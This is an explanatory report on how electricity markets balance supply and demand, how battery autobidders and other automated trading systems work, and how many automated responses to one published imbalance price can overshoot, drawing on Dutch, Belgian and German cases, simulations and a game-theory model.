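# AI agents in electricity markets: trading, grid balancing, cascade risk and oversight

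## How electricity markets keep supply and demand equal

An electricity market is a set of auctions and trading platforms on which operators of power stations and batteries, retailers and large consumers buy and sell electrical energy before they deliver or use it. Software now does much of this trading. An automated bidding system, or autobidder, computes and submits offers for a battery, a plant or a portfolio, with or without machine learning. An AI agent pursues a given goal by choosing and carrying out actions itself, in this case buying, selling or controlling power. Both operate under rules that exist because electricity supply and demand must stay equal at every moment, a physical constraint few other commodities have.

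### Why supply has to match demand

Power stations must feed as much power into the grid as customers take out at every moment. In a conventional station, a heavy rotor turns in step with the alternating current. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the rotors' kinetic energy, so the rotors slow down and the current's frequency falls (*The importance of inertia in electricity grids*, by the equipment maker SSS Clutch). A surplus speeds the rotors up and raises the frequency. Measuring the frequency therefore shows whether supply matches demand. The target is 50 hertz in Europe and Australia and 60 hertz in the United States, where the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2020) attributes departures from the target to mismatches between load and generation.

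Every grid has a system operator that keeps supply and demand equal from second to second, within narrow tolerances. Britain's must routinely hold the frequency within 0.5 hertz of 50 hertz and aims for 0.2, according to NESO's *What is frequency?*. In Germany, the federal regulator, Bundesnetzagentur, warns that a change of more than 0.2 hertz triggers protection equipment, which disconnects networks and plants.

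Electricity is very hard to store on a large scale, so plants have to generate it as customers use it. Bundesnetzagentur's *This is how the electricity market works* contrasts it with potatoes, which a buyer can take home and chill for later. Batteries and pumped-hydro reservoirs can shift some energy by a few hours before they run out. Demand doesn't adjust much either, because most households pay a tariff that doesn't change with the wholesale price and so have no financial reason to use less during a shortage. When the wind drops or a large plant fails, nearly all of the adjustment has to come from generators that can still produce more, and the last ones called on can be very expensive.

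### The merit order and the clearing price

In an auction for a given hour, each generator states how much it can produce and the lowest price it would accept. The auctioneer ranks the offers from cheapest to most expensive (the merit order) and accepts them in turn until they cover demand. The last offer accepted sets the price for everyone, called the uniform clearing price.

Offers are usually close to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Marginal cost is almost zero for wind, solar and run-of-river plants, as the Bundesnetzagentur notes, while coal and gas plants have to buy fuel. As an illustration, suppose four plants serve a region that needs 900 megawatts (MW) for one hour, first in steady wind and then in weak wind.

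| Plant | Offer (€/MWh) | Capacity (MW) | Output in steady wind (MW) | Output in weak wind (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind farm | 5 | 400 | 400 | 250 |
| Coal plant | 60 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Gas plant | 90 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| Oil plant | 250 | 200 | 0 | 50 |
| **Clearing price (€/MWh)** | | | **90** | **250** |

In steady wind the gas plant sets the price, and buyers pay 900 × €90 = €81,000 for the hour. In weak wind the region loses 150 MW, a sixth of what it needs. The gas plant covers 100 MW of the gap and the oil plant covers the other 50 MW. The oil plant then sets the price for the whole hour, which raises the bill to 900 × €250 = €225,000. If customers had cut their use by 60 MW, the oil plant would have stayed off, the price would have returned to €90, and the bill would have been €75,600. If demand in weak wind rose past 1,050 MW, no offers would remain and the price would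 go to the cap set by the market's rules.

The wind farm offered its power at €5 and collected €90 or €250. FERC's *RTO in America*, a public guide with a similar three-plant example, defends this by arguing that high margins for cheap plants encourage companies to build more of them, but concedes that not everyone accepts the justification in all circumstances. A second argument is that the rule encourages generators to offer power at cost. A generator that raises its offer above cost risks losing its place in the ranking, and gains nothing unless its own offer sets the price or it owns other plants that profit when the price goes up. These exceptions hardly matter in a market with many small sellers, but they matter a great deal when there are few.

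### One megawatt-hour from contract to settlement

Electricity for a given moment changes hands several times before that moment arrives. Take one megawatt-hour (MWh) that a German retailer needs for its customers between 18:00 and 18:15 on a Wednesday, and a wind farm that plans to produce it. Spread over a quarter of an hour, it is a flow of 4 MW. (The prices are again invented.)

**Forward contracts.** Retailers and generators can fix a price up to several years ahead, on an exchange or directly with each other. *Market rules for different electricity market timeframes*, from ACER, the EU agency that coordinates national energy regulators, describes these deals as hedges against the short-term price. A year in advance, our retailer agrees to a price of €80, though no plant has received any instructions yet. If the day-ahead price is €90, the counterparty owes the retailer €10; if it is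 €70, the retailer owes the counterparty €10.

In the day-ahead auction, buyers and sellers submit orders for electricity to be delivered the next day. The power exchange EPEX SPOT opens its order book 45 days before delivery, closes it at 12:00 the day before, and accepts orders from both software and people (EPEX SPOT, 2024). The exchanges then pass all their bids to a single algorithm, Euphemia, which uses these bids and the capacity of the lines between countries to calculate prices, matched trades and cross-border flows for the whole day (NEMO Committee, the exchanges' joint body). According to ENTSO-E, the European association of grid operators, the areas in this common auction account for 98.6% of EU consumption, and the trades it matches are worth about €200 million on an average day (*Single Day-ahead Coupling (SDAC)*).

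Until autumn 2025, the standard product covered one hour. The NEMO Committee announced the change to quarter-hours from delivery day 1 October 2025 in *15-Minute MTU in SDAC Was Implemented* (2025), though ENTSO-E's *SDAC 15-min MTU Information Package* (2025) records an exemption for Ireland. A day now has 96 prices instead of 24. To handle the larger problem, the Market Coupling Steering Committee (2024), which oversees the common auction, planned to give the algorithm 30 minutes of computing time instead of 17. Results come out around one o'clock. In our example, the price is €90, the wind farm sells its megawatt-hour, and the retailer pays €80 net after receiving €10 from the forward contract.

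**Intraday trading.** Forecasts improve as delivery approaches, and firms trade to correct their positions. At three on Wednesday afternoon, a new forecast puts the wind farm's output at only 0.8 MWh, so its owner buys the missing 0.2 MWh from a gas plant at €120 per MWh, for €24. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, trading in Germany continues until 30 minutes before delivery, and within one operator's control area until five minutes before. Cross-border trading stops earlier. ACER (2025) approved moving its deadline from 60 minutes before delivery to 30, and the Croatian grid operator HOPS reported in *European intraday market moves closer to real time* (2026) that the first borders switched on 14 January 2026. In February 2026, ENTSO-E's *TSO- and border-based derogation overview for 30-minute Intraday Cross-Zonal Gate Closure Time* (2026) listed exemptions for Belgium and the Netherlands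 into early 2027, and for France, Spain, Portugal and Poland until 2029.

**Balancing.** At 18:00 the market for this quarter-hour has closed, and the wind is weaker still. The farm produces 0.7 MWh, which is 0.1 MWh too little. One such error is trivial, but a forecast that is wrong for one wind farm is often wrong for its neighbours too. The system operator now draws on reserves, which are capacity it has arranged to call on when supply and demand differ. In Germany frequency containment reserves have to be fully available within 30 seconds, automatic frequency restoration reserves within five minutes, and manual frequency restoration reserves within 15 minutes. According to *Balancing markets*, by the Dutch operator TenneT, equipment that measures the frequency starts the containment reserves without an order from the operator, the operator's control system calls the automatic restoration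 reserves, and only the manual reserves, the slowest of the three, wait for a person in the control room to activate them.

**Imbalance settlement.** European rules place each grid connection under a balance responsible party, a firm that pays or is paid for its imbalance, which is the difference between the power it actually fed in or took out and the amount scheduled in its trades. Imbalances are settled in 15-minute periods, normally at a single price for surpluses and shortages alike, which depends mainly on what the operator paid for balancing energy in that period (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026, *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*). If the price is €300 per MWh, the party responsible for the wind farm owes 0.1 × €300 = €30 for its 0.1 MWh shortage. The farm's owner ends with €90 − €24 − €30 = €36. Had the three o'clock forecast been right, the owner would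 have bought all 0.3 MWh at €120 and kept €54, which is €18 more on a single megawatt-hour. Such savings are a large part of what firms hope to gain from forecasting software.

Bundesnetzagentur likens the charge to a penalty for departing from schedule, which fits a firm whose error adds to the grid's shortage. But a firm that happened to have a surplus of 0.1 MWh in the same quarter-hour also departed from schedule, and it collects €30. When the grid as a whole has too much power, the price can fall below zero, and firms with a surplus then have to pay. A firm can therefore profit by deliberately departing from its schedule in the direction that helps the grid, which is known as implicit balancing.

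### Who decides what each plant does

In most of Europe, firms known as balance responsible parties choose which of their power stations and batteries to run, submit schedules, and can revise them as the intraday market moves. The system operator corrects any remaining imbalance. Tolstrup and colleagues place operators on a spectrum from proactive ones, which start slower plants ahead of an expected imbalance, to reactive ones, which wait until close to real time and rely on the imbalance price to prompt firms to act first. TenneT describes itself as reactive. It acts only on imbalances that have already occurred and publishes live prices so that firms can respond.

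Australia and the organised US markets use central dispatch instead. The operator collects offers from the plants, solves one optimisation for the whole system, and tells each plant how much to produce.

Australia's National Electricity Market (NEM) matches supply and demand every five minutes, or roughly 105,000 times a year according to WattClarity's *Watt’s Within a Dispatch Interval?*. Large generators and loads must take part, and all their energy passes through the pool at the five-minute price, as Open Electricity's *Slicing and dicing pricing* explains. The operator, AEMO, runs a program called the NEM dispatch engine. According to the University of Queensland's *What is the National Electricity Market?*, the engine takes in offers, forecast demand and transmission line limits across five regions, and picks the cheapest offers first. Batteries can bid both to consume and to generate.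 Australia has no binding day-ahead auction like Europe's, so generators and retailers who want price certainty use financial contracts outside the pool.

US operators run two linked markets. In the day-ahead market the operator chooses the cheapest set of plants to meet the next day's forecast, and FERC describes the result as a financial commitment. In the real-time market it updates the instructions every few minutes and settles only the differences. A plant that sold 100 MWh a day ahead at $50 and delivers 90 has to buy back the other 10 at the real-time price. At $80 that costs it $800 out of its $5,000. This does the work of Europe's imbalance settlement, but with an operator that has been steering the plant throughout. (The division between continents is not clean. The EU's balancing regulation has an article on central dispatch, as the list in ENTSO-E's *Electricity Balancing* shows,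 because some European operators use it as well.)

An autobidder's job differs between the two arrangements. Under central dispatch, it submits offers, and the operator's dispatch engine turns them into targets for the plant. In Europe, a firm's software can start or stop a battery without an instruction from the operator, who may learn of the change only from its effect on the grid.

Prices also differ by place. If a line between a windy coast and a city is full, one more megawatt-hour of wind cannot reach the city, and a local gas plant has to run. Power might then be worth $5 on the coast and $90 in the city. US markets use locational marginal prices, which FERC breaks into the cost of producing the next unit of energy, the energy lost on the way, and congestion on the lines. *Markets and Pricing*, a university lecture (Ferris, 2026), notes that US operators compute these prices every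 five minutes from actual grid conditions. Nodal pricing gives each of many points its own price, while zonal pricing gives one price to a wide area. Europe uses zones, some as large as Germany and Luxembourg together, and Australia uses its five regions. Every battery in a zone gets the same price, even when a line within the zone is full and the same response would help the grid on one side of the line but harm it on the other.

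### What happens when trading stops

An electricity trade ends in a physical flow. If an auction fails, customers keep drawing power at the same rate, and plants have to supply it even if nobody has agreed a price. A stock exchange, by contrast, can suspend a share for an afternoon without changing what its owners hold. Electricity market operators therefore plan for failures. Under EPEX SPOT's fallback manual, the exchanges have to separate the coupled markets if the preliminary day-ahead results have not arrived by 14:20. Australia's operator, AEMO, cannot wait that long, because its next dispatch is never more than five minutes away. Its *Dispatch information* calls a failure of the engine to find a solution "unacceptable". When the limits on plants and lines cannot all hold at once, AEMO's procedure sets a penalty price for breaking each limit, and the engine calculates the least costly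 breach. It then runs again with the broken limits relaxed, so that the interval still has a price.

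## How automated systems bid, buy and dispatch power

A market that clears every five minutes gives a battery's owner 288 chances a day to change an offer. A coal plant's owner can ignore most of them, but a battery holds only a few hours of energy, and what it sells now it can't sell later. A new forecast of evening prices therefore also changes what the battery should offer in the afternoon. In RenewEconomy's *It's been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms*, the commentator Declan Kelly argues that a large Australian battery without bidding software would need a big team of traders or lose badly to its competitors.

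### From data to dispatch

Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) describes Mosaic, the bidding software that the company sells to battery owners. The software reads the battery's charge and condition from sensors at the plant. A machine-learning model forecasts prices for the coming hours, which depend largely on electricity demand, wind and sunshine. An optimiser then searches for the most profitable schedule for charging and discharging the battery within given limits.

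The software turns that schedule into a bid, which lists how much the battery would buy or sell at each of several prices and how much power it can physically deliver in each interval. The Australian operator's dispatch engine uses the bid to set a target, which the battery's controls follow. Five minutes later, the battery's charge has changed and the forecast may have too, so the software repeats the process. If the new schedule differs from the old one, the software sends a rebid, which changes the offer after its first submission and before dispatch.

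Mosaic's users mostly set limits rather than approve every bid, which would mean checking one every five minutes, day and night. They choose the prices at which the software may offer, enter the battery's physical limits and decide how much risk to accept. During the day, a trader can add a preference that steers the schedule, impose a limit that the optimiser must respect, or enter a bid by hand. Fluence says every plant has a trader on shift around the clock. It also says that on several days of very high prices in June 2025, many batteries rebid less often than usual and within narrower price ranges, which it takes as a sign that traders were involved. Fluence was arguing against a new disclosure rule, so it had a reason to emphasise the traders' role.

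An owner can also give up control over its bids. The Australian Energy Regulator's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) rates automated bidding as higher risk when bids go straight to the market operator and the owner cannot check or adjust them. Once the dispatch engine has issued a target, a corrected bid can only help in a later interval.

### The battery's problem, with numbers

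The optimiser looks for the schedule that earns the most from price differences after subtracting the cost of wear. For a day divided into hours, the problem is:

maximise Σ [ pₜ × (dₜ − cₜ) − w × dₜ ]

Here pₜ is the price in hour t, cₜ is the energy the battery buys in that hour, and dₜ is the energy it sells. The wear cost w is a charge for each megawatt-hour sold, because every cycle ages the cells. The schedule has to respect three limits:

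- Power: neither cₜ nor dₜ can exceed P, the most the battery can move in an hour.
- Energy: the stored energy eₜ stays between zero and the capacity E.
- Efficiency: eₜ = eₜ₋₁ + η × cₜ − dₜ, where η is the share of the purchased energy that remains after losses.

This example uses a battery that can buy or sell 10 MWh in an hour and store 18 MWh. It loses 10% of what it buys, so filling it takes 20 MWh. Wear costs €15 per MWh sold. The battery starts and ends the day empty, and it is too small to affect the price. The prices in the table below are invented, and prices in the hours not shown stay between €50 and €65.

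| Hour | Forecast price (€/MWh) | Planned schedule | Actual price (€/MWh) | Best schedule in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00–04:00 | 50 | idle | 50 | idle |
| 07:00–08:00 | 68 | idle | 68 | idle |
| 08:00–09:00 | 65 | idle | 65 | idle |
| 12:00–14:00 | 20 | buy 20 MWh | 20 | buy 20 MWh |
| 18:00–19:00 | 110 | sell 8 MWh | 70 | idle |
| 19:00–20:00 | 140 | sell 10 MWh | 90 | sell 8 MWh |
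| 20:00–21:00 | 100 | idle | 160 | sell 10 MWh |

The plan leaves out the morning peak because selling then would lose money. Energy bought at €50 costs €50 ÷ 0.9 = €55.56 for each megawatt-hour discharged, and wear adds €15, so the sale price would have to exceed €70.56, but it only reaches €68. Buying 20 MWh at midday for €20 each costs €400, and selling 10 MWh at €140 and 8 MWh at €110 brings in €2,280. After €270 of wear, the expected profit is €1,610.

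Now suppose the wind stays strong into the early evening and the peak arrives an hour late. The software had offered the battery's energy at a very low price to make sure it would sell in the chosen hours, so the battery sells everything before the peak. Revenue is 8 × €70 + 10 × €90 = €1,460, and the profit drops to €790. With a perfect forecast, the profit would have been €1,650. A rebid can recover most of the difference. If a better forecast arrives just before 19:00, the software can hold back the remaining 10 MWh, sell it at €160, and finish the day with a profit of €1,490.

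A bad forecast can also make a battery run when it should have stayed idle. If the software had expected €90 in both morning hours, it would have bought 20 MWh overnight, sold it at €68 and €65, and lost €70 on the extra cycle.

In the example, the rebid pays only because the second forecast is better than the first. Modo Energy (2025), an analytics firm, compared the earnings of Australian batteries and likewise found that accurate forecasting raised earnings but frequent rebidding didn't. It also found that rebids close to dispatch were essential, and that batteries using the same autobidder could earn very different amounts.

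Real schedules are harder than this one because a battery can also earn money by providing reserves, and any capacity it sets aside for that is unavailable for ordinary sales. In its 2026 submission to the same Australian consultation, AFMA, a financial markets industry body, says batteries rebid so much more than conventional plants because they need to manage one store of energy across several markets and time frames.

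### Fixed rules, optimisers, learning agents and language models

The simplest autobidder follows a fixed rule, such as "buy below €30, sell above €100". If prices follow the forecast, this rule sells 10 MWh at €110 and 8 MWh at €140 and earns €1,550, only €60 less than the optimiser. On the day of the late peak, it sells nothing until the price reaches €160. It then earns €1,050, compared with €790 from the optimiser's plan without a rebid, and has 8 MWh left over. A fixed rule doesn't rely on a forecast, but someone has to choose the two thresholds, and on a day when the price never passes €100 the battery sells nothing. Fixed rules are in live use. According to Kelly, owners of wind and solar farms adopted basic bidding software early because their strategies were simple and they didn't want to pay for a trading floor.

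Optimisers are also in live use, doing the job described above for many large batteries. Kelly names Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic among the best-known products in Australia, with Optigrid and Hachicko as newer rivals. By its own count, Fluence had "optimised or contracted" 16 GW of wind, solar and storage worldwide by September 2025, a figure that may include plants that don't yet run on Mosaic. Neoen, a battery owner, calls auto-bidding critical to its Australian operations in its submission to the consultation (2026), but sees a risk to the market if too many plants rely on one supplier's software without safeguards to keep them separate.

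A learning agent improves its bidding by trial and error, usually through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program towards actions that bring more reward. The agent learns a policy, a rule for turning the current situation directly into a bid. In Mosaic, by contrast, machine learning predicts the price and a conventional optimiser picks the schedule. Vendors' descriptions often don't make clear which approach a product uses. Casey reports in *Senkron Digital launches intelligent trading platform* that the company's new product, available first in Türkiye, includes an AI trading bot that "learns from market patterns". That could mean a learned bidding policy, or just a forecast trained on past prices.

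Fluence considers reinforcement learning impractical for battery bidding because such methods can't reliably respect physical limits or warranty terms, though a separate check could block or trim any bid that breaks a limit. Training is the harder problem. Trial and error with a real battery costs money, so researchers mostly train learning agents in simulated markets or on old prices. Old prices don't react to the agent's bids, so a battery large enough to lower the evening peak price by selling into it will look more profitable in such a test than it would be in the market. Good results in simulation are therefore poor evidence of what a learning agent would earn, and Fluence's account is some evidence that at least one large supplier isn't using such agents.

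Agents built on large language models (LLMs) work in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model plans a step, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats, sometimes with checkpoints where a person has to approve an action. The paper finds that such agents struggle most with tasks such as long-horizon planning, where it isn't immediately clear whether a plan is good and early mistakes compound. That makes an LLM an odd choice for scheduling a battery, which an optimiser can do quickly and exactly once it has a forecast. The LLM could be more useful in supporting the optimiser, for example by reading a notice that a power line will be out of service and proposing a new limit for a trader to approve.

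Neither the AER's bulletin nor Kelly's survey of Australian autobidders mentions an LLM submitting live bids. Firms don't have to disclose their methods, so this is only weak evidence that LLMs aren't being used. Live use of fixed rules and optimisers is currently well documented, but the public evidence for learning agents and LLMs consists mainly of simulations and vaguely worded product claims.

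### Large buyers and household devices

A large buyer of electricity runs much the same loop, but starts from its own demand. Suppose a factory expects to use 100 MWh tomorrow and has already fixed the price of 70 MWh through forward contracts. Its software bids for the other 30 MWh in the day-ahead auction, up to a price limit that a manager sets. If the next morning's forecast puts demand at 95 MWh, the software sells 5 MWh back in the intraday market. Some buyers can also move their consumption to cheaper hours. On the day in the table, a cold store that did 4 MWh of cooling at midday instead of at 19:00 would expect to save 4 × €120 = €480, as long as the food stayed cold enough. Managers tend to make the larger decisions themselves, such as how much to buy years ahead and from whom.

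Energy retailers are among the largest buyers of electricity, and some are investing in trading software. The Turkish business daily Dünya reports in *Elektrik ticareti algoritmalara geçiyor* that the British retailer Octopus Energy bought the Danish firm BD Energy for an undisclosed price. BD Energy was founded in 2022 and uses machine learning and forecasting models to trade on price differences in the day-ahead and intraday markets. It operates in 25 price zones across 15 countries and has made more than 1.8 million trades. It still employs electricity traders alongside its analysts and programmers. According to Dünya, people in such firms increasingly build the algorithms, set the risk limits and take over when the market behaves unusually, while software handles routine price comparisons.

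An electricity retailer or device maker can remotely control car chargers, batteries and heating in homes. A car that needs 21 kWh by seven in the morning and charges at 7 kW needs three hours of charging, and the software can pick the three cheapest hours of the night. The driver sets the deadline and can override the schedule, but doesn't approve each start and stop. A hundred thousand of these chargers running at the same time draw 700 MW, as much as a large power station produces.

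Energy companies use Octopus's software platform, Kraken, to manage tens of millions of customer accounts worldwide, Dünya reports. That number is a poor measure of automated control, because a company can manage an account without controlling anything in the customer's home.

### How much of the market runs automatically

Australia has the best evidence on rebids. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) reports that auto-bidding now accounts for the "vast majority" of rebids by renewable plants and batteries, but gives no percentage. The AER's *Wholesale electricity market performance report 2026* (2026) says that total rebids rose from 5.4 million in 2020 to 73 million in 2025, and attributes the growth to automated bidding. The 2025 total averages 200,000 rebids a day, but Modo Energy counts only about 30,000 energy bids a day in the same year. The two sources must be counting different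 things, so the growth is more informative than either total.

Installed battery capacity in the Australian market rose from 2.2 GW to 6.1 GW during 2025, according to regulator data reported in ESD News' *Renewables easing wholesale electricity market pressure*. Kelly writes that every large battery there uses some kind of bidding platform. If he is right, nearly all of that capacity bids through software, though traders still write some of the bids.

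ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026) cites press analysis that automated systems handled 70% of the volume traded on the European exchange EPEX in 2024, up from 44% in 2020. In August, ACER (2026) said algorithmic trading was growing but gave no newer share. Only 671 of the 21,169 firms on the EU's register of energy traders, about 3%, have declared that they trade by algorithm. ACER suspects that many firms have failed to declare it. Even if the 3% is accurate, it is compatible with the 70%, because a small number of very active firms can account for most of the volume.

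Trades in Europe's coupled intraday market have become smaller and more frequent. The NEMO Committee's *CACM Annual Report 2025* shows 515 million trades in 2025, up from 208 million in 2024, while the volume grew only from 207 to 287 TWh. The average trade shrank from about 1 MWh to 0.56 MWh. Software that splits large orders into many small ones would produce this pattern, but the count also includes trades by people.

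None of these figures covers the United States, where the binding day-ahead market makes the Australian rebid counts a poor guide.

There is no reliable figure for AI agents anywhere. The definitions that ACER and AER use cover any program that sets the terms of an order with little or no human involvement, whether it follows a fixed rule or has learned its own policy. Even automated and human bids are hard to tell apart. In March, AER (2026) opened a consultation on auto-bidding transparency, which proposed that firms disclose whether an autobidder had made each rebid. Fluence objected that for most battery rebids, a trader changes a setting and the software then writes and sends the bid, and predicted that many firms would label everything as automated. From 29 October 2027, European trade reports will include a code for the algorithm behind each transaction. That should give ACER a much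 better count of algorithmic trades, but the code alone won't show whether the algorithm is a fixed rule, an optimiser or a learning agent.

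## How automated responses to one price signal overshoot

To earn money from implicit balancing, a battery owner needs to know whether the grid has too little power or too much, and how much they would be paid for helping to correct it. The system operators of Belgium and the Netherlands publish this information every minute. Bidding software can read each new figure and change a battery's output almost at once, but every other owner's software reads the same figure at the same time. If their combined response exceeds the imbalance, a shortage becomes a surplus, or a surplus a shortage, a few minutes later.

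### The feedback loop

Suppose a power station fails and leaves the grid 100 MW short. The operator activates reserves, which cost more than ordinary power, so the imbalance price rises. A minute or two later the operator publishes the new price on its website, and batteries discharge to earn it. The shortage shrinks, the operator needs less reserve, and the price falls. The batteries don't receive the lower price until the next update, and by then they may have supplied more than the grid lacked.

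A simple equation describes the loop:

x(t) = d − g × x(t−1)

Here d is the underlying shortage, x(t) is the shortage that reserves must cover at step t (negative for a surplus), and g is how many megawatts the batteries together supply per megawatt of shortage one step earlier. One step is the time the batteries take to respond to a change in the imbalance. The table starts with a 100 MW shortage and no battery response. Its last column replaces the fixed g with a 150 MW fleet that can only switch between full discharge and full charge.

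| Step | g = 0.5 (MW) | g = 1.5 (MW) | 150 MW on-off fleet (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | −50 | −50 |
| 2 | 75 | 175 | 250 |
| 3 | 62.5 | −162.5 | −50 |
| 4 | 68.8 | 343.8 | 250 |
| 5 | 65.6 | −415.6 | −50 |

With g at 0.5, the shortage settles at d ÷ (1 + g), which is 66.7 MW. Each step multiplies the distance from that level by −g, so the distance halves. With g at 1.5, the distance grows by half at each step, and the grid swings between ever larger shortages and surpluses. At the tipping point, g = 1, the imbalance alternates between 100 MW and zero indefinitely. Ten owners whose batteries each supply 0.15 MW per megawatt of shortage together produce a g of 1.5, though none of them alone would cause growing swings.

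Real swings can't grow forever, because batteries have a maximum output. Many also don't adjust their output in proportion to the price. Under on-off control, a battery runs either at full power or not at all, depending on two fixed price thresholds. The fleet in the last column discharges 150 MW whenever the latest figure shows a shortage, even one of only 20 MW, and charges whenever it shows a surplus. Its swings reach full size by the second step and stay there, so reserves alternately cover a 250 MW shortage and absorb a 50 MW surplus.

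Under on-off control, whether the response overshoots depends on the size of the fleet compared with the imbalance. A 60 MW fleet would cut the 100 MW shortage to 40 MW and keep it there if the price stayed above the fleet's threshold. It also helps if owners choose different thresholds, because their batteries then switch on at different prices.

### Why operators encourage the response

Belgium has relied on implicit balancing for more than a decade. Its system operator, Elia, used to charge different prices for surpluses and shortages, so a firm gained little by helping the grid. Tolstrup and colleagues write that during large imbalances, firms that happened to be helping often returned to their schedules and worsened the imbalance, and Elia frequently had to ask neighbouring operators for support. In January 2012, Elia introduced a single price for both directions. By the middle of that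 year, greenhouse owners with about 500 MW of small heat-and-power plants had started adjusting their output to the price, and they supplied up to 200 MW of support in real time. Elia hadn't planned this, but it welcomed the help and later changed its contracts so that larger firms could take part.

Belgium, where demand peaks at about 10 GW, has added 14 GW of renewable capacity since 2009. Yet its system imbalances are back at their 2009 level, and Elia's contracted reserves have stayed stable. Implicit balancing also brings in small plants whose owners can't justify the tests and contracts needed to sell reserves. To keep some control, Elia lets only firms with physical plants take deliberate positions, and it can order them back to their schedules.

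The figures come from Elia itself, and a trend over 15 years has many causes. Germany doesn't formally allow implicit balancing, but it halved its contracted reserves between 2008 and 2024 while its wind and solar capacity grew sixfold. Tolstrup and colleagues report that researchers mostly credit fast intraday trading, cooperation between the four German operators and better forecasts. They also suspect that German firms practise implicit balancing anyway, since a ban is hard to enforce when firms can profit from breaking it.

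### The Dutch oscillations

The clearest measured overshoot comes from the Netherlands. In November 2024 the Dutch grid operator, TenneT, reported persistent swings of up to 1 GW in the reserves it was activating, and attributed them to firms' very large and fast response to its live data. It warned that the swings endangered the stability of the whole continental grid, which shares one frequency. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (Lips and Lens, 2025) lists TenneT's countermeasures. TenneT temporarily raised the delay in publishing its data from two minutes to five, arranged more reserves and redesigned the controller that activates them. It also limited how fast plants and batteries may change their output to 20% of capacity per minute, so a battery that could reach full power in 15 seconds now has to take five minutes.

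Whether AI was involved is unknown. Lips and Lens say the firms' control and decision methods are not public. The size and speed of the response suggest automation, but a simple on-off rule could produce it as easily as a learning agent.

The continental grid narrowly stayed within its yearly limit on frequency deviations in 2024. ENTSO-E's *LFC Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 14,670 minutes against a limit of 15,000. The total doesn't show how many of those minutes were due to Dutch batteries, or to implicit balancing anywhere.

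Evidence of overshoot in Belgium is less direct. Tolstrup and colleagues note that batteries can wait until the last minutes of a quarter-hour, when the price is easier to predict, and then deliver a short burst at high power. If several do so at once, the deviation can be large. Elia is considering limits on how fast batteries may ramp, which suggests it takes the problem seriously but isn't evidence of how big the swings have been.

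### The Belgian simulation

Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, estimated how much more automatic response Belgium could use before the response did harm. They took the country's actual imbalance for each minute of 2023 and added a simulated fleet of batteries. Each minute, the simulator picked the cheapest reserve offers that would cover the remaining imbalance and calculated the price from the reserves used so far in that quarter-hour. The batteries received this price after a delay, which is two minutes in Belgium.

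Every battery used on-off control and could store two hours of output at full power. The researchers used 2022 data to tune the price thresholds for three kinds of owner. Owners indifferent to risk held 20% of the capacity, moderately cautious owners held 60%, and very cautious owners held the other 20%.

The first batteries lowered balancing costs and made very large imbalances rarer. Costs were lowest with about 200 MW of added capacity, at roughly 12.5% below their starting level. With more batteries, costs rose again, and from about 450 MW they were higher than at the start. By then the batteries were overshooting so often that the operator had to pay for reserves to correct them, and it didn't recover the full cost through imbalance settlement.

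Owners had no financial reason to stop adding batteries at 200 MW. Profit per megawatt fell steeply as the first batteries joined and more slowly after that, but it was still positive after the fleet began to raise the operator's costs. Above 100 MW, very cautious owners earned more per megawatt than moderately cautious ones. Bruninx and colleagues suggest that the very cautious owners' stricter thresholds kept them idle when an overshoot was likely. In a variant where owners indifferent to risk held 60% of the capacity, the operator's costs climbed much higher.

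As the fleet grew, the minute-by-minute imbalances changed markedly, but the 15-minute averages hardly moved. The on-off column in the table above shows how this can happen. The imbalance alternates between 250 MW and −50 MW, which average 100 MW, the same shortage as with no batteries. An operator that looked only at the 15-minute averages would see an ordinary shortage, while its reserves swung by 300 MW at every step.

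The simulation is simpler than the real grid in several ways:

- It calculates reserves once a minute, whereas Elia recalculates its automatic reserves every four seconds.
- It ignores reserves shared with neighbouring countries, which Belgium began to use after 2023.
- Its operator only reacts to imbalances and activates all reserves in a single step.
- The cost figures leave out real firms' settlement payments, because the researchers had no data on those firms' positions.
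- The added response comes only from batteries, though wind farms can also respond by cutting their output.

The most important simplification is probably that the batteries never forecast prices or allow for their own effect on them. A company that owned most of a 450 MW fleet would soon notice that its own trading was worsening the prices it received. An owner with 10 MW has much less reason to hold back, so the assumption fits a market with many small owners better than one with a few large ones. Real firms were already responding to prices in 2023, and the historical data include their response. The 200 MW and 450 MW are therefore additions to that response, and both figures would change with the mix of owners and software.

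### Why firms may not learn to hold back

Firms that cause an overshoot lose money, which might make them more careful. Lips and Lens tested this with a game between two firms. In their model of the German grid, a power station fails and leaves a shortage of 200 MW. Each firm can switch on 150 MW. If only one responds, the shortage drops to 50 MW and that firm gains G. If both respond, they create a surplus of 100 MW and each loses L. A firm that does not respond earns nothing.

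The best outcome for the grid is that one firm responds and the other doesn't. Once they are in that position, neither gains by changing course, but nothing in the game settles which firm gets to respond. If they can't agree to take turns, each may respond some of the time. When the rival responds with probability p, a firm that responds earns on average

(1 − p) × G − p × L

This is zero when p = G ÷ (G + L), so the firm then does equally well by responding or staying out. If both firms respond with that probability, they overshoot in p² of cases.

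Timing strongly affects how often the firms overshoot. Under German pricing, if they respond one minute after the failure with fast equipment, G is 0.28 and L is 0.44 on the paper's scale, so each responds about 39% of the time and they overshoot in about 15% of cases. If they respond after ten minutes with slow equipment, G is 0.27 and L is only 0.11, so each responds 71% of the time and they overshoot in half of all cases. Overshooting late costs less, probably because the grid has already been short for most of the quarter-hour.

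Lips and Lens then simulated firms that learned from repeated play. When the firms chose with some randomness, the average chance of an overshoot was between 14% and 26%, depending on timing, equipment and pricing rules. When each firm always chose the option that had worked best so far, the average dropped below 1%, because nearly always one firm ended up responding while the other stayed out.

The paper concludes that the risk is inherent in smart balancing, another name for implicit balancing. The second result suggests that this conclusion is a little too strong, at least for two firms that meet repeatedly. Hundreds of firms would find it much harder to divide the roles, especially as new batteries keep joining and owners update their software. Lips and Lens suggest a communication channel so that firms could take turns.

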